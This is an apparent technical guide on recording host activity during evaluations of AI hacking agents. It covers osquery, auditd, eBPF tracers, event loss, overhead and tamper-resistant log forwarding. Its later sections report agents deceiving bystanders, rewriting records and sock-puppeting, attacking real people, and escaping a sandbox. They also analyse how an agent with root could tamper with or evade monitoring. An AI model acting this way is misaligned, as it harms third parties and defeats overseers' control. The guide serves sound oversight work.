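osquery presents a machine as a set of database tables that people can search with SQL, a standard query language. For example, `SELECT name, pid FROM processes;` lists the running processes. The program has two forms. `osqueryi` is a shell for typing queries by hand, and `osqueryd` is a background service that runs them on a schedule.

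Most osquery tables show the host's current state, such as its processes, users or open ports, which osquery reads from the operating system when a query runs. Other tables, whose names end in `_events`, store events as they happen so that they can be queried later. The two kinds of table can return very different records of the same attack.

The event tables depend on other sources in the operating system, and osquery documents which flags turn them on. These are the most relevant ones on Linux and Windows:

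| Table | Source | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `process_events` | Linux audit system | Program starts |
| `socket_events` | Linux audit system | Network connections |
| `process_file_events` | Linux audit system | File changes, with the process responsible |
| `file_events` | inotify, a Linux file-notification service | File changes, without the process |
| `process_etw_events` | Event Tracing for Windows | Process starts and stops |
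| `ntfs_journal_events` | The Windows file system's change journal | File changes, without the process |
| `windows_events` | Windows event log | Copies of events from chosen logs |

On Linux, osquery can also report when a process accesses a file, but only in directories that the administrator lists separately. The Windows journal doesn't record reads. An evaluator can instead make `windows_events` collect the security log and Sysmon's log, but osquery then only passes on other collectors' records.

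Strong's *osquery 5.8.1* reports that osquery added process events on Windows in version 5.8. These events are worth testing before use, because a user named Paul_B on osquery's chat forum described Windows 11 machines that recorded processes stopping but not starting. On Linux, osquery's sample connection record has a local port of 0, so it lacks the actual local port, which auditd also omits.

### Why polling misses short commands

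A state table contains a process only if the process is running when osquery reads the table. Suppose osquery does this every *T* seconds, and a process lives for *d* seconds, where *d* is shorter than *T*. The next poll sees the process only if it starts during the last *d* seconds before that poll. If it is equally likely to start at any moment, the probability is

*P*(seen) = *d* / *T*

A command that lasts 0.2 seconds therefore has a 0.2/10 = 2% chance of appearing in a poll that runs every 10 seconds. If an agent runs 100 such commands at unrelated times, the evaluator will see two on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none (0.98 to the power of 100).

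Polling is even less useful when agents run commands in quick succession, as they often do. A script that runs 25 of these commands one after another takes five seconds. A poll has an even chance of landing during the script, and if it does, it records only one of the 25 commands.

Polling faster helps only a little. osquery schedules queries in whole seconds, so the shortest interval is one second, which raises the chance of catching a 0.2-second command to 20%. Polling is a reasonable way to find longer-lived processes, such as a listener that waits an hour for a connection or a remote-control program that stays on the host, because they appear in every poll while they run. But an evaluator can't use an empty result to show that a command never ran.

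### Keeping osquery's events

Event tables avoid the sampling problem, but osquery keeps their contents only for a limited time. The default is 3,600 seconds according to osquery's *Command-line flags* page, but one day according to its page on the event framework. The `osquery_flags` table shows the value in use. osquery removes expired events only when someone queries an event table, so the first query after a long wait can still return them.

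The limit on the number of events is a bigger risk. By default, osquery keeps the latest 50,000 events. A host that produces ten events per second reaches this limit in about 83 minutes, a small fraction of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. An evaluator who queries the table only at the end could lose the first part of the attack. Scheduling a query every minute prevents this, because osquery then logs the new events each time. The evaluator should also test a very long command line, since another setting limits each returned value to a size of 512 by default.

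osquery also limits itself. A watchdog process checks the worker process that runs the queries, and restarts it if it uses more than 200 MB of memory or more than 10% of the machine's total processor time for 12 seconds. This is sensible on an office laptop. On a target, a burst of activity from the agent can push osquery over the limit and trigger a restart in the middle of the attack, when the evaluator most needs the events. Setting `--watchdog_level=-1` removes these limits but keeps the watchdog, which osquery also uses to load extensions.

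On Linux, osquery's audit-based tables compete with auditd for the kernel's audit stream, and osquery's documentation recommends turning auditd off. If `--audit_allow_config` is on, osquery can also replace the evaluator's audit rules. Osquery's own eBPF tables used to offer a way to avoid these problems, but its developers have deprecated them and plan to remove them in version 6.0.0.

For ground truth, it is better for auditd to read the audit stream, since its raw records contain more detail than osquery's tables. By default, osquery does not use the audit system, so its state tables work alongside auditd without reconfiguration. `file_events` also works alongside auditd, but it relies on inotify, which can miss changes. According to osquery's documentation, inotify stops watching a file after it is deleted and may miss changes made through a hard link.

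### Snapshots before and after a run

osquery is most useful for finding what an agent left behind. The evaluator runs the same queries just before the agent starts and just after it finishes, then compares the results. On a Linux target, the queries could include:

```sql
-- Accounts, and the SSH keys that can log in to them
SELECT username, uid, shell FROM users;
SELECT username, key FROM users CROSS JOIN authorized_keys USING (uid);

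-- Scheduled commands, setuid programs and open ports
SELECT path, command FROM crontab;
SELECT path, username, permissions FROM suid_bin;
SELECT pid, port, address FROM listening_ports;

-- Hashes of the modules that check passwords
SELECT path, sha256 FROM hash
WHERE directory = '/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/security';
```

A new line in `crontab` would reveal one of the routes to root in CAM-LDS that involves no privilege change. A different hash in the last query's results would reveal the same dataset's backdoored login module, even if the collector had missed the rename that put it in place. On Windows, the `services` and `scheduled_tasks` tables serve the same purpose.

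The comparison doesn't show when a change happened or which process made it. The evaluator has to find those details in the event log, but now knows which file or account to search for. The comparison also misses anything the agent created and removed during the run, such as a temporary account. Some differences will come from the machine's normal activity, so it helps to compare two snapshots of an idle copy of the host to see what changes without an agent.

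### What each collector covers

The best starting point for most ranges is auditd or an eBPF tracer on each Linux host, Sysmon and the security log on each Windows host, and osquery snapshots on both. The table compares the four collectors on the three kinds of event.

| Collector | Process creation | Privilege change | File access |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | Yes, with arguments and user IDs | Yes for identity calls and setuid programs, but earlier IDs come from previous events | Opens of chosen files, including refused ones |
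| eBPF tracer | Yes, with container details if the tracer adds them | Yes, with IDs and capabilities from before and after | Opens and reads; refused opens need a system-call hook |
| Sysmon | Yes, with process GUID, logon ID and parent | Only through the user and integrity level of new processes | Creation, overwriting and deletion; reads need security event 4663 |
| osquery | Yes in event tables; state tables miss most short processes | Only through user IDs at program start on Linux, or changes between snapshots | Changes to chosen files; access events on Linux only |

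## Measuring event loss and the cost of recording

When programs produce records faster than a collector can store them, its buffer fills and it must either drop records or make the programs wait. Englander (2020), in the kernel patch *report audit wait metric in audit status reply*, notes that some administrators prefer to make programs wait, even though this may slow the machine, because they consider lost events worse. Both can be problems for an evaluator, since gaps weaken the record and a slow target can change the test.

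Suppose programs produce *r* records per second, the collector stores *s* per second, and the buffer holds *B* records. If *r* is larger than *s*, an empty buffer fills after

*B* / (*r* − *s*) seconds.

When a host produces 20,000 records per second and stores 12,000, a buffer of 8,192 records fills in about one second. The collector then either drops 40% of new records or slows the programs until they produce only 12,000 per second. A larger buffer can absorb a short burst, but it doesn't help with a sustained load.

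Agents cause such loads during ordinary attacks, for example by running a vulnerability scan like the one in CAM-LDS. Guessing passwords over SSH makes the server start at least one process for each connection, and compiling an exploit can start several programs for every source file. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the load from AI agents in 144 runs of programming tasks. The agents used little processor time on average, but their activity came in bursts of one or two seconds, mostly during tool calls. In most runs, the agent at some point repeated the same test command, in one case 56 times in a row. These figures describe processor and memory use in programming, so the event rates of a hacking agent still need to be measured.

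### What collectors lose when they record everything

*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) compared collectors on a laptop-class machine with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The tests recorded 80 system calls, including every read and write, far more than the rule set for a target host covers. The two workloads were postmark, which imitates the file activity of a mail server, and shbm, a shell script that repeatedly starts `/bin/echo`.

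auditd lost nothing, but shbm ran about 5 times slower and postmark about 8 times slower. The other tools let the programs run and dropped records. CamFlow, a research system, lost about 66% of the file events that the team counted in postmark, and a second one, ProvBPF, lost about 98%. To find out whether speed was the cause, the team added pauses to the workloads. Sysdig recorded everything once the pauses had slowed the programs about threefold, while CamFlow needed a slowdown of 8 to 16 times.

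On a newer machine with 12 cores, Sysdig lost over 95% of events in the worst case. On the postmark benchmark, Tetragon and Tracee lost about 90% of events, while Sysdig lost 60%. Sekar and colleagues doubt that the developers of Tetragon and Tracee meant them to log every system call. An evaluator who uses Tetragon to watch two files puts a much lighter load on it.

Their own eBPF collector, eAudit, lost nothing on any workload, even at about 17 million system calls per second. It gets there mainly by sending records in batches. On the 12-core machine, putting one message into the shared ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the reader took about 2.9. A collector that does both for every system call spends 3.7 microseconds per call, which limits it to a few hundred thousand calls per second. eAudit first gathers 100 records in a small buffer on each core and normally wakes the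 reader after eight such batches, so the cost per call is

0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds.

Without batching, eAudit lost up to 60% of events, but batching leaves records longer in memory, where an attacker with root can destroy them.

eAudit's processor time came to 4–5% of the time used by postmark and shbm. Programs took 18% longer on average across all the workloads, or 5.8% longer without the three that the team had designed to push the machine to its limit. For a range, eAudit's main drawbacks are practical. Houssel and colleagues list it as unmaintained, and it doesn't identify containers.

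Houssel and colleagues also tested eAudit themselves, in virtual machines running Fedora 35. They generated 50,000 each of network connections, new files and program starts, and counted how many each tool recorded at its default settings. eAudit again lost nothing. SPADE, which builds a graph of processes and files from auditd records, lost 91–99%. CamFlow lost 95–96% of the network connections and new files but none of the program starts, so a test of program starts alone would have missed its losses.

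### How one busy process hides the others

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies how one process can cause the loss of another's records. Most collectors pass records from all processes through the same reader. If one process makes system calls very quickly, it can use up the reader's capacity, causing the collector to drop records from processes that made only a few calls.

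The first test ran loops of `write` calls on machines with 1 to 32 cores. Sysdig dropped about a third of events on one core and more than 98% on 32. Linux Audit, the system behind auditd, dropped nearly all events once the loops reached 1% of their top speed.

Their second test is more like an evaluation range. Two websites ran on one 16-core server, and 20 simulated visitors kept the first one busy. The team then made a connection through the second site and checked whether the collector had recorded anything about it. In 120 trials, Sysdig and Linux Audit missed the connection every time, and LTTng, another kernel tracer, missed it 107 times. When each site had its own limit on processor time, Sysdig still missed 115 connections and the other two did no better. The connection produced only a handful of events, which any collector could easily have recorded on an idle machine.

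NoDrop, the collector Jiang and colleagues built, makes each thread process its own records, so a busy thread slows only itself. It recorded the connection in all 120 trials and slowed applications by about 6.6% compared with unmodified Linux. It needs its own kernel module, so it is harder to install in a range than auditd or an eBPF tool. A simpler precaution is to keep background load, such as simulated users, off the targets whose records matter most.

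### Why the results for auditd disagree

The three studies give very different pictures of the same audit system.

| Test | What the team counted | Events lost | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark and shbm, one thread, best settings found | System calls in auditd's log | None | 5 to 8 times slower |
| `write` loops on every core, largest usable queue | Events that reached user space | Over 99% | Slowed other programs on one core |
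| 50,000 events of each kind, SPADE at default settings | Events in SPADE's output | 91–99% | 13.4% more processor time for program starts |

The wait time probably explains much of the difference between the first two tests. If a process has to wait for room in the audit queue, it slows to the rate auditd can handle, and little or nothing is lost. A 99% loss suggests that processes weren't waiting. Servers are sometimes run with waiting off. Bosch (2018), in *configuration for busy docker host*, posted the audit status of a server with a wait time of 0, a queue limit of 524,288 records and 52 records lost. With waiting off, a bigger queue makes little difference under heavy load. Jiang and colleagues could raise the limit to 77,000 messages before the machine crashed, and at their top rate of 1.6 million events per second per core, one core would fill that queue in about a twentieth of a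 second.

SPADE's result may have more to do with the software that reads events from auditd. If that software is slow, auditd's plugin queue can overflow even when the kernel's queue is fine. Grubb diagnosed such a case on the audit mailing list in 2021. A user had set the plugin queue to about 90 records, which Grubb estimated would hold only 20 to 30 events, and auditd was dropping events that the kernel had delivered. If SPADE lost its events this way, auditd's own log could still have been complete. SPADE might also leave out or merge some events when it builds its graph, and these would look like losses in a count of its output. Houssel and colleagues don't separate these causes.

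Of the three results, the 5-to-8-fold slowdown is the best guide to what auditd does when it has to record everything and is allowed to make programs wait. For a short list of rules on a quiet server, all three are probably far too pessimistic. None of them predicts the loss on a particular target, because the loss depends on the target's rules, its wait time and the programs that read its records.

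### Making each event cheaper

Recording fewer events reduces overhead the most. With auditd, using fewer rules also helps, because the kernel checks system-call rules whenever any program makes a system call. *auditctl(8)* recommends combining rules that differ only in the call they name. The rule set for a target host does this for `execve` and `execveat`.

With eBPF, the choice of hook affects the overhead. Houssel and colleagues measured this on a 24-core machine running Linux 6.1, using the same three kinds of workload in Docker containers. The table shows how much extra processor time each workload needed, averaged over ten runs.

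| Hook | Result of the operation recorded? | Connections | New files | New processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint at the start of the system call | No | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| fentry on a security function | No | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| fentry and fexit on a security function | Yes | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| kprobe on the start and return of a security function | Yes | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
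| Security-module (LSM) hook | Yes | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

The fentry hook adds the least overhead if the evaluator records only attempts. If the record must also show whether the kernel allowed the operation, the security-module hook adds less, because it needs one program instead of two. It also runs less often when recording new files. The kernel calls it only when it creates a file, which happens 50,000 times in this test. A tracer at the system call inspects all 100,000 opens, and runs 200,000 times if it also checks the results.

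The time each event takes also depends on what the program does at the hook. In tests for *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), an eBPF program that looked up a file's path took about 240 nanoseconds per event, 169 of them for the path lookup. A tracer that compares inode numbers avoids this lookup.

An evaluator who needs records from only one container can reduce overhead more by filtering earlier. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and compared ways of tracing only one. For the process workload, the security-module program added 0.45% overhead when the kernel ran it only for the chosen container, 0.85% when the program checked the container, and 1.66% when it recorded both containers and left the filtering to user space. The last method also doubled the number of stored records. These differences in overhead are too small to justify the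 risk of missing a container escape.

### A calibration with 50,000 program starts

An evaluator can measure loss directly by running a workload with a known number of witness events and counting how many reach the log. Houssel and colleagues used this formula:

loss = 1 − (recorded events / expected events)

The test should run on a copy of the target with the same kernel, rules and processor cores as in the real run. On a Linux host with the audit rules given earlier, the following commands start a harmless program 50,000 times and count the starts in the log:

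```bash
auditctl -s                      # note "lost" and the waiting time

for i in $(seq 1 50000); do
    /bin/true "witness-$i"
done

sleep 10                         # let auditd empty its queue
auditctl -s                      # compare with the first reading

ausearch --input-logs --raw -k exec |
    grep -oE 'witness-[0-9]+' | sort -u | wc -l
```

The full path keeps the shell from using its own built-in `true`. The number in each argument shows which process starts are missing as well as how many. For a second test, the evaluator should change the word `witness`, or records from the first test will hide missing ones from the second.

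If the log contains 48,500 different numbers, the loss is 1 − 48,500/50,000, or 3%. The kernel's `lost` counter, which counts records rather than events, helps locate the problem. If the kernel dropped all the records of the 1,500 missing starts, at six or seven each, the counter should have risen by roughly 9,000 to 10,500. A smaller rise can mean that the kernel dropped only part of each event, such as the record with the arguments. If the counter hasn't risen, the records probably disappeared later, for example because auditd deleted old log files to make room. When another machine stores the records, the evaluator should repeat the count there, since the local log can be complete while the copy isn't.

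A loop like this runs one program at a time, so a good result shows only that the collector can handle the loop's event rate. To find the rate to test, the evaluator can run the agent a few times and count events in the busiest seconds. If the collector dropped records or made programs wait in these trial runs, the count will be too low. An eBPF program that only adds to a counter gives a better figure, because it doesn't have to store each event. The evaluator then runs enough copies of the loop at once to reach that rate, each with a different word in place of `witness`, and keeps them running for at least as long as the agent's longest burst. File opens and connections need their own tests, as CamFlow's mixed results show.

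The same method works for other collectors, with their own drop counters in place of `lost`. It is especially useful on Windows, where a loop can start a small program with numbered arguments and the evaluator can count Sysmon's process creation events. Jiang and colleagues argue that a busy process can crowd out other processes' records on Windows too, but they tested only Linux.

Events are lost when the buffer is full, so a test that never fills it gives no information about losses under that condition, even if none of the 50,000 events is missing. Such losses aren't independent, so the rule of three, which would put the loss rate below 3/50,000, or 0.006%, with 95% confidence, doesn't apply.

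### Why a low average loss can mislead

Suppose a run produces one million events over ten hours, and the collector drops 1,800 of the 2,000 events in a two-second burst. The average loss over the run is only 0.18%, but if the agent became root during the burst, there is about a 90% chance that the record of it is missing.

This coincidence is quite likely because an agent may try dozens of exploits in a loop, and the one that works then succeeds during the burst. The events that explain a break-in, such as the exploit starting, an ID changing and a root shell opening, also tend to occur within a fraction of a second of each other. Losing one often means losing all of them, so the evaluator can't rely on the second record of a witness set to make up for the first.

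The evaluator therefore needs to know when losses occurred, and can find out by saving timestamped readings of the collector's drop counters about once a second during the run. For auditd, the `backlog` field is worth saving too, because it shows how close the queue came to its limit. If `lost` rises only between 14:03:10 and 14:03:11, the evaluator can't take a missing record from that second as evidence that nothing happened, but still has good reason to trust the log for the rest of the hour.

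Another way to detect loss is to start a small program on each target once a second, giving it the next number each time. In a run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, that adds about 55,000 events, and a gap in the numbers shows when events were lost, even if no counter registered the loss. This method can miss a loss that lasts half a second. It can also miss one that affects a single processor core, because Sysdig and some other collectors keep a separate buffer for each core. Running the program on each core in turn makes the second kind of miss less likely.

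### Disk space

In Sekar and colleagues' tests, three minutes of postmark produced 9 GB of Sysdig records, 26 GB of auditd records and 41 GB of CamFlow records. The average system call took 850 bytes in auditd's log, 175 in Sysdig's and 17 in eAudit's.

A narrower rule set needs much less storage. At 850 bytes per event, the 40,000 events from the CAM-LDS scan would take about 34 MB. A target that averages ten events per second would produce nearly 0.5 GB in a 15.4-hour run, and twelve runs on 20 such hosts would need about 110 GB. Program starts take more space than most other events, so measuring a trial run is safer than relying on these estimates.

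Compression reduces the total log size, but it is better to compress after the run. Sekar and colleagues found that collectors lost much more data on recent versions of Fedora, which compress files as they are written and so store them more slowly. `gzip` later reduced eAudit's postmark records from 430 MB to 141 MB.

### When recording changes the result

Suppose the harness stops any command after 120 seconds, and an exploit normally takes 30. If recording makes the target five times slower, the exploit needs 150 seconds and the command times out. The agent may then abandon the exploit as if the flaw weren't there, and the evaluator would record a failure caused by the slowdown.

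Some exploits also depend on timing. To exploit a race condition, the attacker has to change something in the short interval between when a program checks it and when the program uses it. Recording makes this easier if it delays the program during that interval, and harder if it delays the attacker's own calls, so it could raise or lower a score.

Recording slows small targets the most. Jiang and colleagues found that, when no process was deliberately keeping the machine busy, Sysdig increased the time per request on the web server Nginx by 55% on a virtual machine with one core, but by only 5.5% on one with 32 cores. On a single core, the collector has to take processor time from the program it is recording. In a range made of small virtual machines, giving each target a second core is a precaution that takes few extra resources.

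Total run time is a poor measure of this effect because the agent spends much of the run waiting for the model. If commands take up a fraction *a* of the run and recording makes them take *k* times as long, the run takes 1 − *a* + *ak* times as long. In AgentCgroup's programming tasks, commands took 13–24% of the total time. At 20%, doubling the time commands take would lengthen the run by only 20%, although some commands might exceed their time limits.

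*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code on three programming jobs, running each three times with an eBPF monitor and three times without it. With the monitor, studying a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code took 4.9% longer and compiling took 0.4% longer. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. In *AgentCgroup*, one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three identical attempts. The *AgentSight* test measured time, not task success, and it recorded the machine the agent worked on, not a target under attack.

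An evaluator can test how recording affects scores by running the agent in paired trials. Both runs in a pair use the same starting snapshot, model and budget, but only one has the collector switched on. The evaluator randomizes the order and scores both runs by the flag or hash, since the run without the collector has no host record. The comparison should include success, timeouts and how long each command takes.

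Detecting whether recording changes an agent's success rate takes many runs. If an agent succeeds in all 12 runs without recording, it would have to fail at least five of 12 with recording for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level). Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% would take about 290 runs in each group, which would be impractical for most evaluators if each run lasts 15 hours.

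Evaluators can start with scripted attacks, which cost less than full agent runs. The evaluator takes the commands from a successful run and replays them without the model, a few hundred times with recording and a few hundred times without. The replays show whether any command comes close to its time limit and whether recording changes how often a timing-dependent exploit works. They can't show how an agent would react to a slower target, but if they show no difference in speed or success, the agent has little to react to. If they show a difference, the evaluator can remove audit rules, add a processor core or raise the time limits before starting full runs.

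## Protecting the record from an agent with administrator rights

Besides losing records to overload, a range could lose them because an agent deliberately destroys them. In many ranges, the agent succeeds by becoming root or a domain administrator, and those accounts also control the collector. Two models reached that level in every completed run on Zero Energy, so an evaluator should expect a capable agent to do the same. Records made before the agent gains those rights have to be sent off the target quickly, and later records have to be checked against a source that the agent doesn't control.

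### Do agents tamper with records?

Human attackers often tamper with logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado) cites a finding that investigators found signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they examined. For AI agents, the closest documented case is an incident at AISI in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of a single agent's campaign, so they don't give a reliable rate.

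That agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It wrongly believed that a machine in the range would install the result. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the public history of its changes and used a second account to vouch for itself. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

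The agent edited its own posts and code on a public website, which took no special rights on any host. AISI describes no case of an agent altering a host's audit log, and adds that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. But the incident does document a model rewriting a record under its control after somebody objected to its actions. An agent with root also controls the target's local log, so tampering with host logs is a risk to plan for.

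The agent's motive for altering logs may depend on the range. Altering them does little to help the agent reach its objective if nobody in the range reads them. But if simulated defenders respond to alerts, hiding from them is part of the attack, and the evaluator will want to know whether the agent tried. The NCSC's deputy technology chief said that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

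An agent's stated reasoning is a poor guide to what it does. In October, AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies of the incident in which Mythos 5 targeted a real GitHub project during a test. In AISI's tests, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out anyway, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026). *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026). Such a scan can find suspicious commands, but not changes to a host that the transcripts don't record.

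### The tampering window

The tampering window is the time, or number of records, between an event and the moment its record is safe from changes made on the host. During this window, the record may be in the kernel's queue, the collector's memory or a buffer waiting for the network.

Sekar and colleagues measured how many records were still in memory under heavy load. They stopped a busy program at a random moment, noted the length of the log and waited for the collector to finish writing. Any records the collector added after that must have been in memory when the program stopped. The table shows averages over ten runs for the file workload postmark and the process workload shbm.

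| Collector | Records in memory, postmark | Records in memory, shbm |
|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | about 435,000 | about 280,000 |
| auditd | 79,067 | 87,963 |
| Sysdig | 51,955 | 70,164 |

At these event rates, the window comes to roughly a second. That is long enough to contain a whole break-in.

A target with a short rule list has far fewer records at risk. A rough estimate is

records at risk = records per second × delay in seconds.

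With a delay of half a second, a quiet host producing ten records per second has five records at risk, and a host producing 2,000 per second during a burst has 1,000. The delay also grows during a burst because records wait in a longer queue.

Sekar and colleagues measured the tampering window only until a record reached the log file, because they assumed a protected remote server would hold that file. If the file is on the target, an agent with root can edit it, and the window lasts the whole run. Sending the log to another machine therefore matters more than choosing a faster collector.

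The eAudit collector leaves a window for tampering about 100 times smaller than the other collectors do. It sends records of the most important system calls first, which shrinks the window for those calls by another factor of 100. An evaluator can apply the same principle to other collectors by forwarding program starts, identity changes and canary events immediately and batching bulk file events.

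### Sending records off the host

On Linux, auditd's `audisp-remote` plugin can do the forwarding. These are the main settings in its configuration file, with an invented address:

```
remote_server = 10.99.0.5
port = 60
mode = immediate
format = managed
heartbeat_timeout = 10
```

In `immediate` mode, the plugin tries to send each record as soon as it receives it. In `forward` mode, it first saves records in a queue file on the target, which helps during a network fault but lets root change the records before they are sent. The last line makes the plugin send a small message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds to show that the connection still works. On the receiving machine, setting `tcp_client_max_idle` to 20 makes auditd report any target that sends nothing for more than 20 seconds.

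Windows hosts need the same check, because Windows' built-in event forwarding can hold events for 15 minutes in its normal mode and 30 seconds even in its low-latency mode. An agent may have finished with a host before its events are forwarded.

Immediate forwarding still leaves a short window because the recorded program keeps running while its record is being sent. The collector could make each program wait until its record is safe, but this is slow on a busy machine. In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, writing one 512-byte block over USB 3.0 took about 90 microseconds, and sending 2,000 blocks together raised throughput 41-fold, which is why collectors batch records. On a target that produces only tens of records per second, batching saves too little time to justify a longer window.

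The receiving machine should accept only new records from the targets, so that a target can't delete or replace what it has already sent. For a virtual machine, a virtual serial port is an even simpler channel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer, writes whatever arrives at the port to a file outside the target. The agent can add lines to this file but can't remove any, and it has no log server to attack. Serial ports are slow, so this channel is best for the few events that matter most.

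Forwarding protects only what the target has already sent. An agent that controls the kernel can make the target send false records or none. Ahmad and colleagues ignore everything a machine logs after an attacker has taken over its operating system. An evaluator can't do that, because the agent often steals the credentials and moves to the next host after this point. A better rule is to keep the later records but look for confirmation in other sources before relying on them.

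### Three systems that protect records sooner

Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog, which sends records to a small separate computer attached to the audited machine. The device accepts new records but doesn't let the machine delete old ones. Before a critical event, such as a program start or an ID change, the kernel waits until the device has every record collected so far. The machine sends records of other events within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed programs such as Firefox and the web server Nginx by 6.3% on average.

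Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that HardLog's 15-millisecond delay is too long, because a simple attack on logs took about 5 milliseconds on their machine. The delay is less serious than this comparison suggests, since HardLog protects everything logged so far before each critical event. The delay matters when an exploit takes over the kernel through an ordinary call, such as a file read.

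Their own system, OmniLog, closes this gap by placing a small monitor below the operating system. The monitor runs with higher privileges than the kernel, using processor features that Arm and x86 machines already have. Before letting an event happen, the kernel copies its record into memory that only the monitor controls. Software on the monitor's side later writes the records to a protected drive. OmniLog records every system call and slows applications by 3.2% on Arm and 3.6% on x86.

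Gandhi and colleagues also found that many audit rule sets never create the records that would need protection. They compared 164 published kernel exploits with seven rule sets. On average, the best set covered 15.4% of an exploit's system calls, and five of the seven missed more than 40% of the exploits completely. The comparison looked at the calls inside each exploit's code, so a rule that logs program starts should still record a shell launching the exploit. But an exploit that runs inside an existing process could leave no record.

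The third system, Nitro, makes tampering detectable without preventing it. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built it from eBPF programs, so it needs no special hardware or modified kernel. Before the run, the evaluator gives the target a secret key *K*₁ and keeps a copy. For each record *M*ᵢ, the kernel calculates a short tag that also depends on the previous tag:

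*T*ᵢ = Sign(*K*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₁)

Nitro then overwrites *K*ᵢ with a new key. An agent that later becomes root can find the current key but not the earlier ones, so it can't produce a valid tag for an altered earlier record. The evaluator recalculates the tags from *K*₁, and a mismatch shows that the log has changed. Nitro also periodically saves an encrypted tag, which helps the evaluator narrow down where the change begins.

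| System | Protection | Main assumption | In a disposable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | Keeps records safe, some after up to 15 ms | The agent can't compromise the attached device | Impractical, since each target needs a device |
| OmniLog | Keeps records safe before the event happens | The monitor and the hardware are sound | Possible if the evaluator adapts the range's hypervisor |
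| Nitro | Reveals changes but can't restore records | The agent can't read the key before it gains root | Possible with a suitable kernel and a new key for each run |

All three systems also assume that the kernel works correctly until the agent takes it over. Nitro needs a new key for each run because a target restored from a snapshot would otherwise start with the same secret every time.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that tamper-evident systems raise false alarms after ordinary crashes, when the latest tags or records are lost from memory. Nitro probably has the same problem, because it keeps its current tag in memory. These false alarms could be common in a range, since failed kernel exploits often crash their targets.

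For most ranges, immediate forwarding with priority for critical events is the best choice because it requires little extra software and preserves the records themselves. Nitro is useful when outsiders have to trust the log, provided that an outside reviewer holds the first key. An evaluator who has the key could forge the tags.

### Checks from outside the target

The hypervisor can read a target's memory and disk without going through the target's operating system. An evaluator can save the memory at intervals, use a forensic tool to list the processes in it and compare the list with the collector's records. The evaluator should investigate any process that is in memory but has no start record. The tool needs the exact kernel version to interpret the raw bytes, and saving memory at intervals misses most short-lived processes, as polling does. Saving the memory can also pause the target,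 so the evaluator should check that the pauses don't cause commands to time out.

An osquery snapshot taken at the end of a run could be false, because the agent may control the machine that produces it. The evaluator can instead shut down the target, attach a copy of its disk to a clean machine and compare the copied files with those from before the run.

A traffic capture at the range's virtual switch is another independent source. It shows which machines exchanged data, when and how much, even if a target has stopped sending records. It doesn't show activity that stays on one host or the contents of encrypted traffic, and much of the traffic in Zero Energy was encrypted. Records from the other end of a connection can fill part of this gap, since an agent with root on one server can't change the login record on a second server that it hasn't taken over.

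These checks work only if the agent stays inside its virtual machine and the test network. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated evaluation through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a service that supplies software to the test machines. They then reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly capable models, and describes adding virtual machines and network barriers around the sandbox. Because an agent may still escape, an evaluator should keep the final copy of the logs where neither the range nor the hypervisor's administrator account can overwrite it.

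### A separate monitoring network

Sommestad's *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026) describes ADS-24, a simulated network of 37 Linux and Windows machines in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's range CRATE. The network has four subnets, and none of the attacking, defending or simulated-user agents can reach the one that contains the monitoring machines. Hosts send events from auditd, Sysmon and other sources to a central server there, which runs the security monitoring software Wazuh.

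The automated attacker, Lore, logs its own actions. The log is in the control plane, the part of CRATE that runs the experiments, so defending agents can't see it. AI evaluators can likewise store the harness's transcript separately from both the targets and the host records.

An evaluator should change two features before copying the design. The host where Lore starts has no Wazuh agent, because the experiment needed an attacker that the defenders could never fully remove. For ground truth, that host should have a collector too. All four subnets also share one firewall server, so a single wrong rule could open the monitoring subnet. Zero Energy's router error shows how easily that can happen, and a connection test from every target before each run would catch such an error. The design is also untested against a language model that looks for the monitoring system, because Lore chooses from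 a fixed pool of actions.

### How interference and failure show up

A target that stops sending records may be under an agent's control, or it may have crashed, restarted or lost its network connection. The evaluator has to use evidence from outside the target to distinguish these cases.

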